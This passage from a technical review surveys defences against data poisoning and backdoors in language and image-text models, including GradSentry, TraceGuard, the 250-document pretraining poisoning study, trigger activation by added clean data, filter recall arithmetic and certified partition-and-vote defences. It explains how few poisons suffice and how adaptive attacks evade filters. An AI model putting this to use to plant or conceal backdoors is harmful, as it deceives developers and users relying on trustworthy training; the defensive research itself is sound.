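The entropy is near 0 if one direction dominates the gradient and 1 if all directions are equally strong. Here are two short lists, with log 4 in place of log 16 because each has four singular values:

- **8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5.** The shares are 0.80, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. The entropy is 0.179 + 0.230 + 0.150 + 0.150 = 0.708, and dividing by log 4 = 1.386 gives 0.51.
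- **4, 3, 2 and 1.** The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 1.280, which gives 0.92.

With a threshold of 0.7, GradSentry would keep the first example and remove the second. Scaling every singular value by the same factor wouldn't change either score, so an attacker can't evade the filter just by making the gradient smaller.

Zhao and colleagues expect poisons to have higher entropy because a clean example mostly reinforces patterns the model already knows, while a poisoned one also has to link the trigger to the attacker's output. This second effect spreads the gradient over more directions.

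In the 16 tests at 10% contamination, GradSentry caught every poison and attack success fell to zero. Precision was at least 95% on three of the datasets but only 54% to 58% on WebQA, where the scores of clean and poisoned examples overlapped more. GraCeFul stopped all four attacks on WebQA despite missing about a tenth of the poisons, so a filter didn't need to catch every poison to stop those attacks.

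Scoring takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so a million examples would take between 6 and 14 hours. The time grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

### From 1% to 90% poison

Zhao and colleagues then varied the contamination fraction from 1% to 90%. GradSentry's recall stayed at 100% throughout. Its F1 averaged 82.4% when at most 5% of the data was poisoned, and 98.8% when more than half was. In that higher range, F1 for CUBE and GraCeFul fell to 50% or less.

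Unlike the clustering filters, GradSentry doesn't require poisoned examples to be the minority, because it flags any example with a high entropy score, however many there are. Its reliability depends on how well high entropy predicts poisoning.

GradSentry's F1 may rise with the share of poisons only because there are fewer clean examples to remove by mistake, and not because it separates examples better. A filter that caught every poison and always removed 2.8% of the clean examples, GradSentry's average on poison-free data, would have an F1 of 42% with 1% poison, 79% with 5% and 99.8% with 90%.

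F1 also overstates a filter's performance when contamination is high. If 90% of the data are poisons, deleting the entire dataset gives an F1 of 94.7%. At the same contamination level, a filter with perfect recall and an F1 of 98.8% could still remove about a fifth of the clean examples. The share of clean data kept at each contamination level would be a more useful measure.

The automatic threshold can work poorly. When Zhao and colleagues computed the score from a middle layer of the network, the best possible threshold gave an F1 of 95.4%, but the automatic one gave 18.2%, the same as deleting the whole dataset at 10% contamination. The output layer worked much better, but the best threshold still varied from about 0.70 for some language models to 0.80 for others. A fixed fallback of 0.7 may therefore remove too much clean data for some models, especially when there are no poisons to create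 a second peak in the scores.

### Does the entropy measure poisoning or length?

All four attacks made the model add the same text to its answers, a short invitation to click on a malicious link. This made the poisoned answers longer than the clean ones, and length alone could raise the entropy.

The formula for the gradient shows why. For an answer of T tokens, it is

G = Σ (pₜ − yₜ)hₜᵀ,

where the sum runs over the T tokens. Here pₜ holds the model's predicted probabilities for token t, yₜ has a 1 for the actual token and 0 for all others, and hₜ holds the model's features at that point. Each token adds at most one new direction, so a T-token answer has at most T singular values above zero. Its normalised entropy can't exceed log T / log 16. A three-token answer can score at most 0.40, and no answer with fewer than seven tokens can reach 0.7.

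This limit applies if the loss covers only the answer, as is common in fine-tuning. Many clean answers in these datasets are only a name or a date, so some would pass the filter however strange they were, while the added invitation would make every poisoned answer long enough to get a high score. A fairer test would use poisons that replace the answer with a wrong one of the same length. It would also help to know whether the clean WebQA examples that GradSentry removed had unusually long answers.

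The adaptive attack leaves this question open. Zhao and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew about GradSentry and mixed more ordinary text into each poisoned example but kept the same malicious ending. GradSentry again caught every poisoned example in all eight tests. The researchers didn't test an attacker who directly searches for poisoned examples with low entropy, and they limit their claim of robustness accordingly.

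The datasets had only 3,401 to 5,000 training examples each. Zhao and colleagues also found higher entropy for poisons in six other language models with 6 to 9 billion parameters, but tested those models on just one dataset. The results are weak evidence about tasks with long clean answers, such as summarising or writing code, or about the much larger datasets used for pretraining.

### How TraceGuard finds repeated patterns

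For image-text data, a filter can score how well each caption fits its image, but poisoned pairs may fit too. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested such a score on five successful attacks. With the threshold set to remove 5% of the clean pairs, the filter caught at most 13% of the poisoned ones.

TraceGuard instead looks for patterns across pairs. A few poisons among many clean examples must push the model in the same direction to change its behaviour, so they usually share something, such as a phrase or a false link between two concepts. To find these patterns, TraceGuard uses a fixed copy of CLIP to turn images and texts into features, and finds each one's ten nearest neighbours. It then measures:

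- **Neighbour support.** Take the ten most similar images and average the similarity between their captions and this one. Then do the reverse, starting from the ten most similar captions. This gives two separate measurements.
- **Support gap.** Subtract neighbour support from the similarity that was used to choose the neighbours, and keep the larger gap of the two directions.
- **Neighbour disagreement.** Move to similar images and then to similar captions, and compare the pairs reached with those reached in the opposite order.
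- **Phrase frequency.** Find the share of the dataset that contains the most common phrase in this text.
- **Erasure gain.** Delete one phrase at a time and record the largest rise in neighbour support.

For example, if a picture of a dog has a similarity of 0.85 to its nearest images but its caption has a similarity of only 0.30 to those images' captions, the gap is 0.55. If deleting one phrase raises the caption's similarity to 0.75, the erasure gain is 0.45.

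TraceGuard combines several measurements because no single one works for every attack. Phrase frequency caught all the poisoned examples in one of the five attacks, but the best measurement for another attack caught only 28%.

1. Build five rankings from the six measurements, and count how many of the rankings place each pair in their top 10%.
2. Choose a main ranking whose top pairs also do well in the others.
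3. Decide how large a share p of that ranking to treat as suspect. For each candidate share, calculate the contrast c, which is the average count inside the suspect set minus the average count outside it. Choose the share with the highest value of p(c − 2).
4. Look for phrases that are common in the suspect set and rare elsewhere, or for a sharp drop in one of the measurements. Use either to form an alternative set. Remove the alternative with the highest contrast, or the original suspect set if no alternative qualifies.

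Here are some invented counts for step 3. Each of the five rankings selects its top 10% of pairs, so the average count over the whole dataset is 0.5.

| Share p | Average count inside | Average count outside | Contrast c | p(c − 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0 | 0.32 | 3.68 | 0.084 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 0.20 | 3.00 | 0.100 |
| 20% | 2.1 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.000 |

TraceGuard would start with the top 10%. For a share of 30%, c can't exceed 1.67, so the result is always negative. Larger removals generally have to come from step 4, which can add lower-ranked pairs and drop pairs from the starting set. Against one attack, this step raised recall from 5% to 100% and cut the false-positive rate from 20.1% to 4.4%.

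Li and colleagues tested 19 attack configurations, including attacks on models that match images with text and on models that write about images. These are the averages:

| Filter | Basis of the score | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Fit between image and text | 36.5% | 4.6% |
| VDC | Inconsistencies found by a vision-language model | 46.9% | 23.0% |
| Detect-CLIP | Density of nearby examples | 7.4% | 3.8% |
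| TraceGuard | Agreement between rankings | 98.4% | 5.4% |

After training on the filtered data, attack success was 1% or less in 13 configurations. The BadCLIP++ attack succeeded 4.2% of the time after filtering with TraceGuard and 88.8% of the time after removing the same number of image-text pairs at random, so the smaller dataset doesn't explain the improvement.

Catching most of the poisons did not always stop an attack. TraceGuard caught 91% of the poisons in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack success rate was 93.1% before filtering and 94.0% after. In a separate test of the same attack, removing only the poisons that TraceGuard had caught left the success rate at 79.0%, while removing every poison cut it to 1.6%.

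Precision was often low. The recall and removal figures for BadCLIP++ imply about 300 poisons among 100,000 pairs. TraceGuard caught them all by removing 5,000 pairs, 94% of which were clean.

### Where TraceGuard fails

Li and colleagues adapted three of the attacks to evade TraceGuard. Two became much weaker when their poisons were hard to detect, as the reasoning behind TraceGuard predicts, but the third, Text-Guided Backdoor, did not. The table shows averages over three training runs.

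| Attack | Success without a filter | Recall | Success after TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++, original | 87.4% | 100% | 4.2% |
| BadCLIP++, one adapted version | 8.1% | 1.0% | 10.2% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, original | 26.5% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, one adapted version | 33.9% | 12.7% | 16.5% |

Results for the adapted Text-Guided Backdoor varied a lot between runs, so its apparent gain in strength may be due to chance. The fall in recall is still a serious failure, because most of the poisons escaped detection and the attack remained effective.

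TraceGuard also removed 5% to 10% of the pairs from poison-free, single-source datasets. When Li and colleagues mixed four sources in equal parts, it removed 20% of the total, including 41% of the pairs from one source and 6% from another. The procedure always removes some pairs, because step 3 falls back on the smallest share, 1%, if no share has enough contrast. On clean data, it can therefore waste examples and change the balance between sources.

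TraceGuard's results were uneven when the poisoning rate changed. When BadCLIP++ poisons made up 20% of the data, it removed 20.1% of the data and caught every poison. At four rates below 5%, it removed 10% of the data and caught none. Yet in the main test it caught every BadCLIP++ poison at a rate of about 0.3%. The lower-rate tests used resampled data, so the result must depend on something besides the poisoning rate, such as the size or make-up of the dataset.

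The choice of encoder can matter just as much. Recall on BadCLIP++ was 100% with one version of CLIP and 1% with another. Combining attacks also caused failures. When one dataset contained four attacks, TraceGuard caught at least 90% of the poisons from three of them but almost none from BadCLIP++. A defender who doesn't know the attack has no direct way to tell which encoder will work or whether poisons from a second attack remain.

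The largest dataset in the timing tests had about 592,000 pairs. Encoding and initial scoring took 79 to 107 minutes, and the remaining steps took about two hours. At the same rate, encoding and initial scoring alone would take more than five weeks for LAION-400M, though a defender could divide the work among more machines.

### Influence on a summarisation model

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) studied poisons without triggers. The planted summaries distorted tone, facts or the portrayal of social groups, or added toxic language, so that the trained model would do the same when summarising ordinary documents.

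The filter first fine-tunes the model on the suspect data. It then estimates how much each training example affects the model's loss on 1,000 clean documents. The 20% with the greatest effect become candidates, and separate checks flag those whose summaries have the opposite tone to the document, contain toxic language, contradict the facts or describe social groups unequally.

At 10% contamination, the filter's reported recall was 90.4% and its precision was 89.2%. When Thota and Nilizadeh spread the poisons evenly over high, medium and low levels of influence, recall fell to 73.8% and precision to 84.6%.

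The true recall is probably lower than reported in both cases. In one standard test, 86% of the poisons were among the candidates, but the reported recall was 93%. The later checks can only flag candidates, so the filter can't have caught more than 86% of all the poisons. The reported figure probably counts only the poisons among the candidates, which would put overall recall at about 80%. If the same applies to the spread-out poisons, and the top 20% contained little more than the high-influence third of them, the filter may have caught only about a quarter.

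The missed poisons seem to have done limited harm. Thota and Nilizadeh trained the model to raise its loss on the flagged examples. This removed the unwanted behaviour in 89.2% of cases when the poisons were spread out, close to the 90.5% in the standard test.

In a broader comparison at 10% contamination, this correction worked in 85.3% of cases and took 14 minutes. Retraining without the flagged examples worked in every case and took 18 minutes, so retraining looks like the better choice for small models and datasets like these. Thota and Nilizadeh report that the correction saves much more time on bigger language models.

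### When no single example looks wrong

All these filters depend on being able to identify individual poisoned examples, even if that requires comparing many examples. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that one kind of covert fine-tuning poison largely survived eleven data-level defences, including a random-removal control.

Filtering examples one at a time works poorly against an influence that is weak in each example but consistent across thousands. Suppose poisoning shifts some measurable property of the text by 0.05 standard deviations in every poisoned example. A threshold that removes 5% of clean examples would remove only about 5.5% of poisoned ones. Lowering the threshold would remove more of both at nearly the same rate.

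The same shift could be obvious in the dataset as a whole. The average over 10,000 examples has a standard error of 0.01, so a shift of 0.05 would be five standard errors. To detect it, the defender would need to know which property to measure and have a trusted dataset of the same kind for comparison. Even then, the test couldn't identify which examples to delete, so the defender would have to reject the whole dataset or trace it back to its source.

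## How many planted examples can a filter miss?

Most filters miss some poisoned examples, so a filter's value depends on how much harm the missed ones can do. A large amount of clean data limits that harm if it depends on the poisoned share of the dataset, but not if it depends on the number of poisoned examples. In the second case, a filter that catches 95% of them may still fail.

### The 250-document experiment

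Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch to find out whether a poisoning attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data. They published the results in October 2025 in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on about 10 and about 40 tokens per parameter. Every training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.

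The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured how much adding the trigger to a prompt raised the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the model's output. A rise above 50 meant noticeably garbled text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The share fell by a factor of more than 20, but the attack worked equally well. One likely reason is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they do little to weaken its link to the gibberish. Larger models also learn more from each example.

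Smaller experiments gave similar results. In one, a trigger made a partly trained model switch from English to German. Poisoned examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many the model had seen. In another, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

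The figure of 250 documents isn't a universal threshold. These behaviours are simple, and the pretraining experiments didn't test whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder behaviour that had to survive such training. In a single run, 2,500 documents produced it on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each.

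### When the share or the mixture matters

Draganov and colleagues studied a covert fine-tuning poison whose effect depended on its share of the dataset rather than the number of poisoned examples. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 as with 4,000 among 10,000. Their main attack had no trigger, so clean examples probably pulled the model back towards its usual preferences.

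The general loss of quality also depends on the share of data that is poisoned. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pretraining data and found that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text was roughly Cεᵃ, where C and a varied with model size and training time. This formula has no threshold, so each poisoned example a filter removes reduces the damage a little.

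Clean data can even make a poison stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 examples that carried a hidden tendency to answer in German. Every prompt contained the name Michael, but the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same task without that name, the model answered in German on 72% of ordinary prompts that mentioned Michael.

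Their explanation is that the task and the name always appear together in the poisoned data, so the model can link German to the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean examples break that link and leave the name as the only explanation. A simple regression model describes the strength of the effect as

L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + qm)),

where n is the number of poisons, m is the number of clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the name. With a at 50, c at 1,500 and q at 1, the values that Clarke and colleagues use for illustration, 5,000 poisons have a strength of 0.03 alone and 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples. With 100 poisons, the strength never exceeds 0.07, however much clean data there is. In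 the experiments too, the model needed about 500 poisons among 100,000 clean examples to learn the behaviour.

A defender who replaces most, but not all, of the poisoned examples with clean examples of the same task can activate the backdoor. When all 30,000 training examples were poisoned, the model never answered in German. When 30% were poisoned and the rest were clean, it answered in German 58.7% of the time. For the same reason, a trial run on a suspicious batch alone can miss the backdoor.

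### The recall a filter needs

Suppose an attack needs m documents to work and the attacker plants N. To stop the attack, the filter must leave fewer than m of them, so its recall must exceed 1 − m/N. If the attack needs 250 documents and the attacker plants 10,000, recall must exceed 97.5%.

That may still be too low. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents worked and 100 didn't, but they tested nothing in between, so 200 might also work. A cautious defender would aim to leave no more than 100.

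| Documents planted | Recall that leaves fewer than 250 | Recall that leaves 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | over 50% | 80% |
| 1,000 | over 75% | 90% |
| 10,000 | over 97.5% | 99% |
| 100,000 | over 99.75% | 99.9% |

A filter with recall r raises the number of documents an attacker must plant from 250 to 250/(1 − r). A recall of 50%, which SAGE achieved on Tiny ImageNet, raises it to only 500, while a recall of 99% raises it to 25,000. Planting 25,000 documents is harder and may also make them easier to find, since some filters work better on larger groups.

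The calculation assumes that the missed poisons are as effective as the ones the filter catches. They may be weaker, as many that Telltale missed seem to have been. But an attacker who knows the filter could plant a few hundred documents designed to pass it, and its average recall on other poisons would then be a poor guide to how many of these it misses.

Even a filter with a false-positive rate of 1% would discard about 1.5 million of the largest model's 155 million documents, if clean documents are as long as the poisoned ones were.

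When harm follows the share, the false-positive rate f matters as well as recall. After filtering, the contamination fraction is

(1 − r)ε / ((1 − r)ε + (1 − f)(1 − ε)).

To cut contamination from 10% to 1% of a dataset, a filter that removes no clean examples must remove 90.9% of the contaminated ones. If it also removes 40% of the clean examples, it must remove 94.5% of the contaminated ones. These percentages don't depend on the size of the dataset.

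If recall is lower than the false-positive rate, filtering raises the poisons' share. EPIC raised it from 1% to about 1.5% in the CIFAR-10 test described at the start of this report. The attack still failed in most runs, so the share can't have been the deciding factor. If a poison's effect does grow with its share, such a filter could strengthen the attack.

### Partition and vote

A certified defence comes with a proof that a stated number of altered examples can't change a prediction, so it doesn't need to find the poisons. Levine and Feizi (2020) get such a proof in *Deep Partition Aggregation* by limiting how many models each example can influence.

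1. Assign every training example to one of k partitions, using a rule that depends only on the example itself. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after dividing by k.
2. Train a separate model on each partition, with a fixed random seed and a fixed order of examples, so that the same data always produce the same model.
3. Give a new input to all k models and choose the class with the most votes.

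Adding or deleting one training example changes one partition, so it changes at most one model's vote. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, because the altered version may go into a different partition.

Suppose 50 models vote on a picture. Ship gets 31 votes, aeroplane gets 12 and other classes share the remaining 7. The attacker does best by turning ship votes into aeroplane votes, because each change narrows the gap of 19 by two. After nine changes ship still wins 22 to 21, but a tenth puts aeroplane ahead. The prediction is therefore certified against nine additions or deletions. In general, the certificate is half the gap, rounded down, with a small correction for ties.

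The defender can calculate this without a clean dataset. If the dataset differs from its clean version by at most nine added or deleted examples, training on either gives the same prediction. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data.

Levine and Feizi measure certified accuracy, the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly and that have a certificate of at least a given size. The last column shows the number of changes at which certified accuracy is 50%.

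| Dataset | Partitions | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes at 50% certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

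Certified accuracy falls as the number of changes grows, because pictures with narrow voting gaps lose their certificates first. With k partitions, no certificate can exceed k/2, even if every model agrees. Using more partitions raises that limit but leaves each model with less data. With 1,000 partitions, each CIFAR-10 model trains on only about 50 images, and the vote is wrong more than half the time even without an attack. MNIST digits are much easier to learn from a few examples, so certificates for MNIST are far larger.

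A certificate against 250 added documents would need a lead of about 500 votes. That would require at least 500 language models, nearly all in agreement, each trained on no more than 0.2% of the data. A certificate against 10,000 documents would need about 20,000 models. These numbers are pessimistic in one respect, because the proof allows the attacker to choose a different set of poisoned documents for every test input, while a real attacker has to use the same set for all of them.

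### Larger certificates

Guarantees are much larger if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn features from all the images, without their labels, and only the labels need partitioning. With 1,000 partitions of CIFAR-10, this version reached 89.0% accuracy, and certified accuracy was still 50% at 392 changed labels.

The standard proof also assumes that a single poison can control a model's vote, which is rarely true. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many labels an attacker would have to change to flip each model's vote, then find the smallest total that would change the overall result. Suppose ten models split eight to two and a tie would go to the attacker. The attacker needs three more votes, so the standard certificate is two. If flipping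 each vote takes at least 40 changed labels, the certificate rises to 119.

On CIFAR-10, this method with ten partitions certified up to 26.5% more changed labels for the median test image than the standard method with 1,000 partitions. This method applies only to label changes, and its main results are for a mathematical idealisation of very wide networks.

For general poisoning, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger certificates by using each example to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition-and-vote is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the models learn from as few examples as possible. If the conjecture is right, better voting schemes may not add much more, and large improvements would have to come from models that need less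 data.

Text generation adds another difficulty, because a change in one token affects every later one. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, distinguish a guarantee that the output won't change at all from a guarantee that it won't become a particular harmful output. If 50 models vote on the next token and split 26 to 24 between two options, one changed vote produces a tie. But a harmful token with no votes would need 17 changed votes to tie for the lead. Ghitu and Wicker certified an agent's choice of tools against harmful changes even if up to 0.5% of the training data was altered. Running so many models for each response remains slow.

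Filtering the data before voting can invalidate the proof. Most filters in this report compare examples with one another, so one added poison could shift a threshold or a cluster and change which clean examples the filter removes from many partitions. Running a separate filter inside each partition avoids this, because the poison can still affect only one model. But each filter then has far less data to compare, which would weaken methods that look for small groups of poisons.

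### What RPP certifies

The certificate for RPP, which Lin and colleagues introduced in February 2026, covers whether the filter will detect a poisoned example rather than what the final model will predict.

RPP adds random noise to an image three times and records the largest change in any class's probability each time. The image's score is the average of these three changes. For example, if a poisoned image has a 99% probability of "ship", and its noisy copies have 95%, 97% and 93%, its score is 0.04. Clean images usually score higher, because a trigger tends to keep the prediction fixed. RPP flags images that score below a threshold, chosen so that about 5 of 100 verified clean images are also flagged.

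With this threshold, the false-positive rate should be at most α + 1/(n + 1), where α is the chosen 5% and n is the number of verified images. Here, that bound is about 6%. In the certification tests on CIFAR-10, the measured rate ranged from 5.9% to 29.6%, depending on how unequal the classes were. The bound assumes that the verified images behave like the clean training images, but the network being tested may give more stable predictions on the training images because it has trained on them.

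The detection certificate requires a trigger of at least a certain size, measured as the total change to the pixels:

σ × [Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q)].

Here σ is the noise level, p is the probability of the attacker's class when the trigger is present, and ζ is an upper limit on the poisoned image's score. The term q is an upper limit on how often the image without the trigger is classified as the attacker's class after noise is added. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations. With σ at 1, p at 0.99, ζ at 0.5 and q at 0.05, the trigger's size must be at least 1.62.

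The certificate also has these conditions:

- The network has already learned the backdoor.
- Noise lowers the probability of the attacker's class on triggered images.
- The verified images are clean and come from the same distribution as the dataset.
- The attack uses one trigger and one target class.

Even under these conditions, the certificate seems weaker than described. RPP flags low scores, so guaranteeing detection requires proving that the poisoned image's score is low. The main inequality in the proof gives a lower limit on the score instead. The upper limit, ζ, is an assumption, and Lin and colleagues estimate it with the detection threshold, which assumes that the score is low enough to flag. A large trigger that stops working when noise is added would meet the size requirement but have a high score, so RPP would miss it.

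The experimental results support RPP more strongly than the certificate does. In the certification tests on CIFAR-10, which used BadNets triggers with a size of at least 0.8, recall ranged from 90.4% to 99.9%. With smaller triggers and 10% of the data poisoned, recall was 99.7% with classes of equal size, but 46.5% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest. If an attacker planted 10,000 examples, the filter would miss 10 at 99.9% recall and 960 at 90.4%.
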